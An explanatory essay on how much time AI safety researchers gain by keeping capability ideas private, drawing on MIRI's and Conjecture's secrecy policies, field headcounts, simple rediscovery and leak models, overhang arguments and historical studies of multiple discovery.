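# Whether keeping AI capability ideas private buys time when others rediscover them

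## The question, and who has answered it in practice

Some AI safety researchers keep certain ideas private because they fear that publishing ways to make AI more powerful would bring dangerous systems sooner, before people have learned how to control them. But many more people work on making AI powerful than on making it safe, and if one of them has the same idea four months later, keeping it private may have delayed those systems by four months or less. Researchers disagree about how much time secrecy gains, and a few organisations had to choose a policy without knowing.

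A *capability idea* is an idea that, if it works and people use it, makes AI systems more able or cheaper to build. One example is harmless to describe because it has been public for years. Early in 2022, a team at Google showed that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, solves far more arithmetic word problems when the user first shows it a few worked examples. Within months, another group found that simply telling the model to think step by step also helps a great deal. Anyone with access to a model could use the trick immediately, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. Other capability ideas are more technical, such as methods for training a network with less computation or wasting less of a chip's time.

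Safety researchers come upon capability ideas because they study the same systems. Much of their work is on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and understanding better how a system learns may also show how to make it learn faster. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, explained in *2018 Update* (2018) why this is hard to predict. An alignment result might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound in place of a single number. Interval arithmetic guards against rounding errors but speeds nothing up, so its discoverer can publish without worry. Or the result might resemble probability theory, which cannot by itself sort photographs of cats but was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares found it quite plausible that successful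 work at MIRI would boost capabilities too. In a 2023 essay, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he extended the worry to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. He guessed that interpretability researchers were not yet close to insights that would advance capabilities much, but would find serious ones before they had learned enough to save anybody.

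### The delay in question

*Withholding* means deliberately not publishing an idea, or telling only a few trusted people. Most of those who do this are in the *safety community*, the researchers and organisations whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. They keep ideas from the *capabilities field*, the much larger group of people in companies and universities who work to make AI more capable.

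Suppose a safety researcher has a capability idea today. If she publishes it, the capabilities field will start using it in its leading systems on some date P. If she stays silent, the field will start using it on some date W. The question is how much time her silence adds. This *counterfactual delay* is W − P.

How long a secret lasts is easily confused with how long secrecy delays the field's use of an idea. A secret can end through a leak or through *independent rediscovery*, when someone else reaches the same idea without learning it from the first finder. The idea must then still go through *adoption*, as a published idea would, while people test it, scale it up and build it into leading systems. Suppose an idea needs chips that won't exist for three years. If someone else rediscovers it in year two, the field starts using it in year three whether or not the first finder published, so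 two years of secrecy cause no delay. If instead the field would have adopted the idea within a month of reading it, and nobody else thinks of it for four years, secrecy delays its use by nearly four years, or more if the rediscoverer is slow to persuade others. The delay to AI progress as a whole is a separate question, since developers who lack one idea can often get ahead by other means.

### Policies of silence

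MIRI has the longest history with this question. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003 (MIRI, 2024). In November 2018 Soares announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

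One of his reasons depends on delay. He argued that researchers should hold insights back, possibly for a very long time, until they see where those insights lead, because nobody can say which later ideas a given insight will make possible. He thought this mattered less if *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was close, because MIRI's theoretical results would then come too late to influence how anyone built it. But he was not willing to bet that AGI was that close.

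Soares's other reasons have little to do with what outsiders would discover. He thought MIRI's half-formed ideas were of little use to others and that writing them up took time away from research. Researchers who felt they had to check a thought for danger before telling a colleague also tended to avoid having such thoughts at all. When MIRI set up closed retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would leave the room, they reported thinking more freely. MIRI would have kept these gains even if capabilities researchers had rediscovered everything within a week, so its decision is weaker evidence than it seems that MIRI believed secrecy delays others for long. Soares did list independent rediscovery among the drawbacks of waiting, but his concern was the duplicated work. He expected the rule to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism, and he called these drawbacks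 substantial, but he still expected MIRI's research to go faster on balance.

Conjecture, an alignment company founded in 2022, wrote and published rules that year for its staff about *infohazards*, true information whose spread may cause harm. The rules covered only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, and sorted projects into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | How a project moves to the next level |
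|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Every member of the project and the company's infohazard coordinator agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as the staff of two organisations | Every member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Final: Conjecture assumes that it cannot take information back |

At Conjecture, any new project that could conceivably lead to capabilities progress starts as secret. Staff who leak on purpose, including senior leaders, lose their jobs immediately. Conjecture justified the short lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95^30, or about 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. The calculation assumes that employees leak independently, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption. A secret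 that a whole company knows will probably get out, and then it hardly matters how long the rest of the world would have taken to find it. The company designed the rules to prevent accidental leaks and relied on other measures to deal with spies.

Conjecture's list of presumptive infohazards starts with code and techniques for training networks faster, and specific theories that lead to such techniques. More surprisingly, it also includes the news that Conjecture has used, or is merely interested in using, a published training technique. This makes sense only if the capabilities field overlooks many useful published ideas, so that a hint about which ones deserve attention is worth hiding. On this view, much of the delay comes between an idea's discovery and its adoption.

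In 2024 Tamsin Leake, who founded the small alignment group Orthogonal, went much further and called on safety researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI almost entirely. Leake argued that nearly any such idea helps capabilities more than alignment, because alignment is the harder problem and far more people are ready to use the idea for capabilities. Researchers should instead share ideas privately with colleagues they trust, Leake said, and keep quiet if they have no private channel. Leake did not estimate how much delay this would bring and thought no estimate was necessary, because a small push in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction, and so is drawing attention to something half known already. This seems too quick, since Leake granted that alignment researchers would find it harder to succeed if they could not read each other's work. Whether the time gained is worth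 that setback depends heavily on the length of the delay.

Several people who also worry about catastrophe from AI doubt that keeping capability ideas private gains much time. Leo Gao, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that ideas which help capabilities a lot are rare, and that an idea matters little until somebody has shown that it works. Lawrence Chan, another safety researcher, thought that very few capability insights, if any, had come out of alignment work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, argued that the alignment community is too small to speed up the capabilities field by much even if it tried, but could easily slow itself down by not publishing. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has also worked on alignment, shares the doubt about withholding ideas. These researchers still wouldn't publish everything. Chan, for example, would think twice about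 publishing a tested trick that makes training cheaper.

### How unequal the two sides are

Greenblatt assumed in 2024 that more than ten people were trying to build AGI or improve capabilities for each person working on safety. He described this as an impression, and later counts are also rough.

The most detailed estimate of the safety community's size is Stephen McAleese's. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. He checked the staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and output of some 70 technical organisations, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each. The result is probably too low. One reader noticed that the new dataset had also raised the figures for past years, as would happen if McAleese kept finding people who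 had been in the field all along. The reader suggested that the present count might need raising by 50 to 100%, which would put the technical side at 900 to 1,200.

Counts of safety staff at the large AI companies depend heavily on the definition. For her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), Parmy Olson found about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. Roughly 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where McAleese had put the technical safety staff at 15. Six months of hiring can hardly explain the difference. McAleese had tried to count people who advance safety research full-time, judging by published agendas and results, while Olson presumably included many whose job is to make existing products safe.

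The capabilities field is even harder to measure. The count of 11,000 employees at four companies includes lawyers and salespeople, who won't rediscover research ideas, and leaves out Meta, the Chinese companies and every university. Even so, it amounts to about ten people for each of the 1,100 in McAleese's total, so Greenblatt's ratio looks reasonable and may well be too low. The ratio may also be growing, since McAleese found technical safety staff increasing by 21% a year and a commenter on his analysis put the capabilities field's growth at 30 to 40%.

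Headcount is becoming a worse measure of how hard the field is searching. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building their successors. A program that runs experiments overnight may now find an idea that a safety researcher withholds. But the ratio exaggerates the competition for any particular idea, because most of the 11,000 work on unrelated problems. Only a handful of people in the world might have been doing similar enough work to find an unusual theoretical approach of the sort MIRI favoured.

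### Where the policies stand in 2026

MIRI has largely given up the kind of research that its 2018 rule was meant to protect, so whatever remains of the rule now applies to little. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", a verdict MIRI repeated in its 2024 strategy update. MIRI began scaling back alignment research around the time Soares wrote this and moved towards communications and governance in 2023, according to its year-end review (MIRI, 2024). Its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the mathematical theory of reasoning systems, left in mid-2024 to continue independently. By December 2025 MIRI had a communications team, a governance team and what it called a small amount of technical alignment work (MIRI, 2025). Funding has followed the new strategy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026)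 reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and reserves roughly three times as large as before. MIRI's recent output, up to October 2026, consists of policy memos, news analysis and promotion of a book.

MIRI said it changed course because alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It did not blame the nondisclosure rule, so the change should not be read as a verdict on secrecy. If anything, the failure of its research makes the rule harder to judge. Soares had expected trouble chiefly if the research succeeded, and by his own account it did not, so MIRI may have had few capability ideas worth hiding. MIRI still wants delay, and now asks governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence, which would hold back the capabilities field whether or not anyone rediscovers private ideas.

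Conjecture was still active in 2025, with about ten technical safety staff by McAleese's estimate. The safety community did not generally adopt Leake's appeal, and its members were still debating research directions on public forums in the summer of 2026. Interpretability, which Soares warned might one day need to keep its research private, is among the three largest categories of technical safety work in McAleese's count.

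## Simple models of the time that silence buys

Nobody knows how long a given idea will stay undiscovered, but simple arithmetic shows which unknowns matter most. The rates below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

### A constant chance of rediscovery

Suppose the capabilities field has the same chance of finding a withheld idea each month, however long the idea has been secret. Let L be the *rediscovery rate* per year. The chance that nobody has found the idea after t years is then e^(−Lt), and the average wait is 1/L years. If L is 2, the field has about a 15% chance of finding the idea in any given month, and the average wait is six months. If L is 0.1, the average wait is ten years. The median wait is shorter, at 0.69/L years, because a few ideas stay secret for a very long time and raise the average. With L = 2, the field finds half of all such ideas within about four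 months.

The wait until someone rediscovers an idea equals the time that silence buys only if the field is ready for the idea from the start and adopts a rediscovered idea as quickly as a published one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same kind of model in a note to *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He assumed that each researcher finds each key idea at some small rate r a year, so n researchers find it at the rate n × r. If 200 people work close enough to an idea to find it, and each has about a 1 in 400 chance of finding it in a year, L is 0.5 and the average wait is two years. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and he used it for a different purpose, to compare a lone researcher's chance of building advanced AI with that of a large closed group.

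Secrets also leak. If an idea leaks at a rate M, the two rates add up and the secret lasts 1/(L + M) years on average. Conjecture named no period when it calculated how likely 30 employees are to keep its secrets. If its figures of 99, 95 and 90% for each employee apply to one year, they correspond to leak rates of 0.30, 1.54 and 3.16 a year, and secrets last as long as this on average:

| Average life without leaks | 30 people, 99% reliable | 30 people, 95% reliable | 30 people, 90% reliable |
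|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (L = 2) | 5.2 months | 3.4 months | 2.3 months |
| 2 years (L = 0.5) | 15 months | 5.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 10 years (L = 0.1) | 30 months | 7.3 months | 3.7 months |

Leaks make little difference to an idea that somebody would soon have rediscovered, but they greatly shorten the life of the secrets most worth keeping, which would otherwise have lasted for years. When employees are 95% reliable, an idea that could have stayed hidden for ten years lasts only about twice as long as one that would have come out in six months. If only three such employees know the ten-year idea, it lasts almost four years. The table is somewhat pessimistic because it treats every leak as the end of the secret, and a careless remark may reach only a friend who has no use for it.

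Conjecture added that secrets get harder to keep as time passes and as their number grows. If the leak rate is constant, 30 people who are each 99% likely to keep a secret for a year have only a 5% chance of all keeping it for ten years. The difficulty of keeping many secrets is a reason not to hide every minor finding, because staff with a hundred secrets to keep track of are more likely to let slip the one that matters.

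In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) combines rediscovery and leakage in one equation, but for countries rather than single ideas. A country that trails in AI advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. In his worked example that share is about 11%, as if each of the leader's advances took about nine months to spread, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan fitted these figures to judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence of how fast ideas spread. In the model, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader, because it can do more of its own research. Secrecy can reduce diffusion but can't stop a rival's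 own research, so it delays the strongest rivals least.

### Who else would have to stay silent

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would defend against misuse. Their analysis doesn't use rates. The answer depends partly on *counterfactual possession*, their term for attackers getting the knowledge even without the publication, by discovering it themselves, hearing of it from other attackers, or reading it in somebody else's paper. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use an idea but not to discover it.

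For misuse, this zone probably contains many people, since few criminals are AI researchers. It contains far fewer for capability ideas, because the engineers at leading companies, who can do most with such an idea, are also among the people most likely to think of it. The number rises again in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", where only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had the idea.

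Researchers often defend publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, when two groups have the same idea, each can correctly argue that its silence is useless because the other may publish, and so both publish, although together they could have kept the secret.

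How much a shared rule adds depends on who is likely to find the idea. If a share s of the possible rediscoverers would also stay silent and not use it, the average wait rises from 1/L to 1/((1 − s)L). The wait grows by only a ninth if s is 10%, and doubles if s is 50%. A rule that only safety researchers follow would therefore do little for a faster training method, which thousands of people are looking for, and much more for an insight from a speciality in which half the experts belong to the safety community. Companies that keep a rediscovery to themselves do not count towards s, since they will still use it. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is the right one for someone setting a norm, but a researcher who can't influence anyone else still gains only 1/L on average.

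### A few ideas supply most of the average

So far every idea has had the same rate, but some ideas are surely much harder to find than others. A commenter on *Seth Herd's Shortform*, a thread on the AI Alignment Forum, guessed that ideas spread within a few months and that most parallel inventions are about that far apart. That would put L at roughly 3 or 4 for a typical idea.

Suppose 90% of withheld ideas have L = 2 and the other 10% have L = 0.1. The field finds half of them within about 0.4 years, or five months. Yet the average wait is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 years, and one year of that comes from the 10% with the lower L. Two researchers who agree on the facts may therefore summarize them differently, one saying that secrets usually last a few months and the other that secrecy gains well over a year on average.

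The average depends on waits of ten years or more. If only the next three years count, no secret can contribute more than three years, and the average falls to 0.7 years. The rare ideas then supply a little over a third of that average. Somebody who expects dangerous AI soon should therefore give less weight to the long-lived secrets that make withholding look good on average.

The case for keeping ideas private is no stronger if advanced AI is far off. Bostrom points out that, if it is far enough off, information released today may well have spread widely by the final stage anyway. Secrecy would then delay others for as long as it could, but the delay would end before the period people were worried about.

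A researcher usually can't tell at first which kind of idea she has, but she learns something by waiting. With the same illustrative rates, the chance that her idea is one of the rare ones starts at 10%. If nobody else has found it after six months, the chance rises to 22%; after a year it is 43%, and after two years 83%. The expected remaining wait also grows, from 1.45 years at the start to more than eight years after two years without rediscovery. Holding every idea back for a few months and then checking whether anyone else has found it would therefore sort the ideas to some extent. It would sort them badly if others had found the idea and were also keeping quiet, or if nobody had published it because it does not work.

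### When the field grows

More people looking for ideas should find them sooner. If the rediscovery rate starts at L and grows at a continuous rate g, it is L × e^(gt) after t years, and the chance that nobody has rediscovered the idea by then is e^(−(L/g)(e^(gt) − 1)). The table gives average waits for the same mixture of ideas. The middle column uses growth of 35% a year, the midpoint of a commenter's estimate for the capabilities field, made in response to McAleese's count of safety researchers.

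| | No growth | 35% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ideas (L = 2 at first) | 6.0 months | 5.3 months | 4.7 months |
| Rare ideas (L = 0.1 at first) | 10 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years |
| Average of the mixture | 1.45 years | 0.78 years | 0.60 years |

Growth in the field barely affects common ideas, which come out before the field has grown much. But growth cuts the time that rare ideas stay secret by more than half, and those ideas were the main reason to expect secrecy to gain a lot of time.

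Doubling every year is not an extreme assumption. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles in a year. This excludes the help researchers get from better AI models, which makes research ten times as fast by the end of his example. But more research capacity does not mean proportionally more chances of finding a particular idea, because newcomers crowd into popular topics and AI systems working as researchers may all overlook the same things. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) allows for this by assuming that a hundred copies of the same AI researcher do only ten times the work of one.

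The rate of rediscovery may depend more on computing power than on people. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that discovering better algorithms requires computing power for experiments. In its model, if computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. A shortage of chips would then also delay rediscovery, and a safety researcher who has no means of testing her idea would have less reason to keep it private than she thinks.

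The rate at which people rediscover an idea can also jump. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano recalls that within two months of the 2020 release of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, several people independently thought of letting a model reason in steps. Keeping the idea secret for years before then would have delayed nothing, because it didn't work well on any earlier model.

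### From a late idea to late AI progress

Keeping an idea secret for years can leave AI progress almost unchanged. How much of the delay in the idea's spread becomes a delay in AI progress depends on what the idea does.

The first case is an idea that brings a one-off gain, such as a method that trains an equally good model with half the computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year. The computing power used for training has also doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or fourfold a year, a trend that Gan cites in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Together these make a 14-fold improvement a year, so a twofold gain equals ln 2 / ln 14 = 0.26 years of ordinary progress, or about three months. Keeping the idea secret can't delay progress by more than that, however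 long the secret lasts, because the field will reach the same point by other means.

Silence usually delays things by far less. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at some threshold of ability, which the field would reach at time D if the idea were public. Silence delays the threshold only if nobody rediscovers the idea before D, which has probability e^(−LD). The expected delay is that probability multiplied by (1 − e^(−Lg))/L, where g is now the time that the gain is worth. For a threshold three years away and a twofold gain, keeping an idea with L = 2 private delays the threshold by about four hours on average. For an idea with L = 0.1, the delay is 70 days. Across the mixture, the average delay is a week, although these ideas stay secret for 1.45 years on average. If the threshold is only one year away, the average delay is two and a half weeks, so silence about ideas of this kind is worth more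 when the danger is near.

Extending Bostrom's note one step gives a similar result. He supposed that building advanced AI requires k key ideas, which researchers can look for in any order. If the field has none of them yet and one researcher finds one and keeps it private, her silence delays advanced AI only if the field finds that idea last. This happens one time in k, and the remaining wait then averages 1/L, so the expected delay is 1/(kL). With ten ideas and L = 0.5, the hidden idea is two years late on average, but advanced AI is only about ten weeks late.

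Suppose an idea would speed up all research in the field by 5%. If it stays secret for a year, the field loses about 18 days' work. Unlike the loss from a one-off gain, this loss remains after others rediscover the idea. Later milestones all come late, though by slightly less than 18 days because the field then works 5% faster. If the field's research capacity is also doubling every year, it makes up the lost work sooner, and a milestone that was 18 months away comes about nine days late. Few ideas from a small safety group are likely to speed up the field by 5%, which is like every laboratory in the world hiring one extra researcher for every twenty it has.

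If all later steps depend on an idea and the field needs two years to rediscover it, everything afterwards comes two years late. In Bostrom's example with ten key ideas, this would happen if researchers had to find them in a fixed order, because they couldn't look for the next idea while still missing the one before it. Publishing any one of the ten would then save them two years, compared with ten weeks if they could search in any order. The assumption about order changes the result tenfold, and it is also the hardest to check. Soares argued for withholding ideas because nobody can say beforehand which later ideas an insight will make possible.

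There are two reasons to think that such bottlenecks are rare. First, the field can often find a substitute for the missing idea. If it would do so at a rate S, the bottleneck lasts 1/(L + S) years, so an idea that nobody would rediscover for ten years delays progress by only two if S is 0.4. Second, Christiano argues that most of the things AI progress depends on can't have giant effects, because there are so many of them. He lists talented people and the time to train them, hardware, investment, commercial demand, and good research ideas. When he adds up everything that people blame for speeding up AI, it seems to explain far more than 100% of the variation in its pace. This is a good argument against treating every insight as decisive, but it doesn't rule out that one or two are.

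Bostrom also expected marginal increases in openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development. Publishing could in principle even delay progress. He cites an economic model in which ideas that a donor gives away discourage so much commercial research that growth slows. He still thought it more plausible that a philanthropic funder speeds up progress by supporting open research, at least where the work is theoretical or improves a process.

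### Whether the field makes up for lost time

Some people object that holding progress back now makes it faster later. They call the postponed gains an *overhang*. Developers could make these gains quickly once they tried, and if they did so just as AI was becoming dangerous, safety researchers would have gained time early and lost it when they needed it most.

Christiano estimated this for language model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. In 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models but, he feared, far too little in agents, so a little extra spending could later improve agents very quickly. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would make later progress half a day slower, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work is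 at least twice as valuable once AI systems are very powerful.

His reasoning also applies in reverse to someone who withholds an idea about agents. Let c be the fraction of each day gained that she loses again later, and v the value of a later day relative to a day now. Each day she gains is worth 1 − cv. If c = 0.5 and v = 2, this is zero, so AI arrives half a day later for each day gained, but nobody is safer. If v is still 2 and c rises to 0.9, the result is −0.8 and withholding the idea does harm. If c = 0, she keeps the whole day.

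*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post, argues that people who invoke overhang rarely say whether they mean that it makes a pause harmful or merely less helpful than it looks. In the formula, overhang makes silence less helpful whenever c is above zero, but harmful only when cv is above one. Christiano's own figures put cv right at one. He called agents an unusually favourable case for his argument, and thought the effect was weaker for methods that make language models more efficient, which include many of the capability ideas that safety researchers hide. He also noted that c must average zero over all forms of progress, since speeding up everything by a day brings every date forward by a day.

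The field can catch up in one way through growing computing power, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives an exact formula for this effect. In Gan's example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from automating software engineering to surpassing the top human experts. If developers pause for the first twelve months while their computing power keeps growing, AI surpasses the experts after about 23 months, including the pause, which is only five months late. The first milestones after the pause still come a full year late.

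This does not carry over directly to a withheld idea, because withholding an idea doesn't stop anyone from working. Zach Stein-Perlman goes further in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), saying that overhang clearly does not apply to slowing the spread of ideas. When a limit on training runs ends, developers can jump straight to what they already knew how to do, but people who lack an idea can't make that kind of jump.

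But the ideas they lack remain to be found. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* adds up the capability gained from money, better chips and better software, and assumes that an explosive phase begins when the total reaches a fixed level. If software has advanced less by then, the other two must have advanced more, so automated researchers start with more software improvements left to discover and more chips to run on. In one run of the model, investment grows three times as fast before the explosive phase, which also leaves more software improvements undiscovered, and the phase's top speed roughly doubles. According to the post, a pause in software progress would probably have a similar effect. Some of the model's numbers are arbitrary, and the post warns that it might be wrong in important ways, so the doubling means little. The mechanism is still plausible,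 and it would affect rare ideas most, since human researchers would not have found them by then.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology's advance and rapid catch-up growth followed. The closest case he found was the land speed record. It stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War and made no significant progress until 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines, which engineers had meanwhile developed for aircraft. The record then rose very fast for two years but did not quite return to its earlier trend.

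Heninger's explanations fit bans better than secrets, though. He says that governments seldom lift a ban completely, and that while it lasts, investors and talented people move elsewhere and manufacturers sell less of the equipment the technology needs. When a safety researcher keeps an idea private, money and talent still flow into AI and chips still improve, so the field can make full use of the idea whenever it gets it. Stein-Perlman has a reply that fits secrets better. He argues that better AI models bring in revenue, attract researchers and help with the next round of research, so a field that gets an idea late misses some of these benefits in the meantime and will not catch up completely. Christiano had heard this argument from momentum and thought that the last ten years of AI were evidence against it.

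It is also uncertain whether catching up quickly is worse. In Gan's example, part of the danger comes from the time the world spends with AI at each level of ability. A twelve-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing during it, because developers later pass through the most dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the probability because the world spends the extra time with a more dangerous system. Gan warns that the benefit of an early pause could disappear if faster steps are disproportionately riskier, and people who worry about overhang believe that they are.

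## How often the same discovery is made independently

The oldest evidence on rediscovery consists of lists. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the theory of natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that such discoveries become nearly inevitable once the knowledge they depend on exists. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases. He used the term *multiple* for a discovery that two or more parties make independently and *singleton* for one that a single party makes.

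Merton also proposed that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception" (quoted in Whitty, 2018, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*). He thought many discoveries appear to have been made only once because rivals who were close to the same result dropped it when they read that someone else had reached it. If he was right, almost anyone who keeps an idea private has a competitor working toward it.

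Lists of multiple discoveries don't show how often the same discovery is made independently, because nobody counted the discoveries made only once. They also group together cases with very different gaps between discoveries. Whitty describes the Bernoulli numbers, which were published in Japan in 1712 and in Switzerland in 1713, in posthumous books by two men who had almost certainly never heard of each other. He also describes the classification of certain tilings of the plane, which Kepler published in 1619 and others rediscovered in 1887, 1905 and 1907. If the first discoverer had kept the result private, it would have stayed secret for one year in the first case and 268 years in the second.

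### Estimating the discoveries that nobody shared

In 1978 the psychologist Dean Simonton used a simple model to estimate how many singletons the lists had left out. The model assumes that many people might find a given idea, each independently and with only a small chance. The number who find it then follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. The chance of no finder is e^(−m), of exactly one is m × e^(−m), and of exactly two is (m²/2) × e^(−m). The ratio of pairs to triples in a list of multiples gives an estimate of m, which can then be used to estimate the number of singletons.

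Values of m near one fit the historical lists fairly well. With m = 1, the model compares with Merton's 264 cases like this:

| Independent finders | Share of all ideas | Expected among 264 multiples | Merton's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | – | – |
| One | 36.8% | – | – |
| Two | 18.4% | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 6.1% | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 1.5% | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 0.3% | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 0.06% | 0.6 | 11 |

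On this model, 58% of the ideas that anyone finds are singletons, so Merton was wrong to call them the exception. But most finders have an idea that someone else also finds. Among 1,000 ideas with an average of one finder each, there are 1,000 finders, of whom 368 are alone with their idea and 632 are not. The chance that a finder's idea is also found by someone else is therefore 63%, or 1 − e^(−m) in general, where m is the average number of finders per idea.

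The model's weakness is that it assumes finders don't influence each other. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that scientists communicate, and that news of a discovery discourages others from making it again. The number of finders then depends on both how fast news travels and how ready the idea was to be found. An estimate of m from the seventeenth century, when a result could take years to cross Europe, is of little use for a field whose members read each other's work the same week.

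The model also underestimates the last row of the table, predicting fewer than one discovery with six or more finders where Merton listed eleven. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same long tail of discoveries with many finders in three more collections: 1,434 multiples that Simonton had gathered by hand, 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 that they identified themselves among more than 40 million journal articles. Their own collection uses the loosest definition of a multiple. It groups papers that displaced the same earlier work, and they treat the double helix as a multiple of Watson and Crick with Franklin and Gosling, although Watson and Crick had seen Franklin and Gosling's X-ray results. But the tail appears in all four collections, so the loose definition can't fully explain it.

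The natural explanation is that ideas differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose half of them have m = 0.1 and the other half m = 1.9, so the average is still one. Someone who finds a hard idea has only a 10% chance that anyone else finds it too, compared with 85% for an easy idea. Easy ideas also have nineteen times as many finders, so 95% of finders have an easy one. A finder picked at random therefore has an 81% chance that someone else finds the same idea, rather than the 63% if every idea had m = 1. A researcher with no reason to think her idea is unusually hard to find should expect it to be easier to find than the average idea.

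We can't calculate a yearly rediscovery rate from these figures because they don't measure the time between the first discovery and the second. With an m of one, someone else could make the same discovery next month or in thirty years.

### Matching papers in physics and in AI

Two recent studies used a computer search for matching papers instead of the historians' lists. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) trained a program on the network of citations among 332,518 articles from American Physical Society journals. The program placed each paper at a point determined by the later work that builds on it, so two papers that later physicists use in the same way end up close together, even if their wording differs. They found 18,417 pairs of papers from the same year that were each other's nearest neighbours.

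Nobody could check all of these by hand, so Kim and colleagues read the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 64 belonged to a simultaneous discovery, but in 30 cases the same authors had spread one finding over several publications. That leaves 34 papers, or 43% of the 80, with an independent counterpart. The method also identified the most famous cases, such as the J/ψ particle, which two teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced on 11 November 1974 and published in the same issue of the same journal.

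The 43% is the share of independent discoveries among the most cited of the papers that the program had already picked out as likely twins. It shows that the search works and that important multiples still happen in modern physics, but not that 43% of discoveries in physics are multiples.

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied the method to AI, using 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. The first search produced 483,809 pairs from the same year, most of them accidental matches. The two best matches paired papers on unrelated subjects, because the program had too few citations to place them properly. Huang then removed pairs with a common author and required each paper to have at least three citations from within ICLR, which left 334 pairs.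 Dropping papers without a clear topic left 162. Only four of those pairs were on the same topic, and one of the four passed the final test. Huang concluded that simultaneous discovery is an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics.

That comparison doesn't hold up well. Huang gives no calculation for the factor of ten, and the two studies counted different things. Kim and colleagues identified independent discoveries by looking for authors who acknowledged each other's work, usually in a note that they had just learned of similar work. Huang's final test excludes any pair in which one paper cites the other. It would have excluded the J/ψ papers, which cite each other, and the 1964 papers on the origin of particle masses, since Peter Higgs cited François Englert and Robert Brout. Huang also saw only pairs in which both papers went to ICLR in the same year, although AI researchers publish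 at several other large conferences. The one surviving pair hardly looks like a double discovery. One paper is about the measurements a robot needs to judge whether an object will fit, and the other is a benchmark for safe handling by robot hands.

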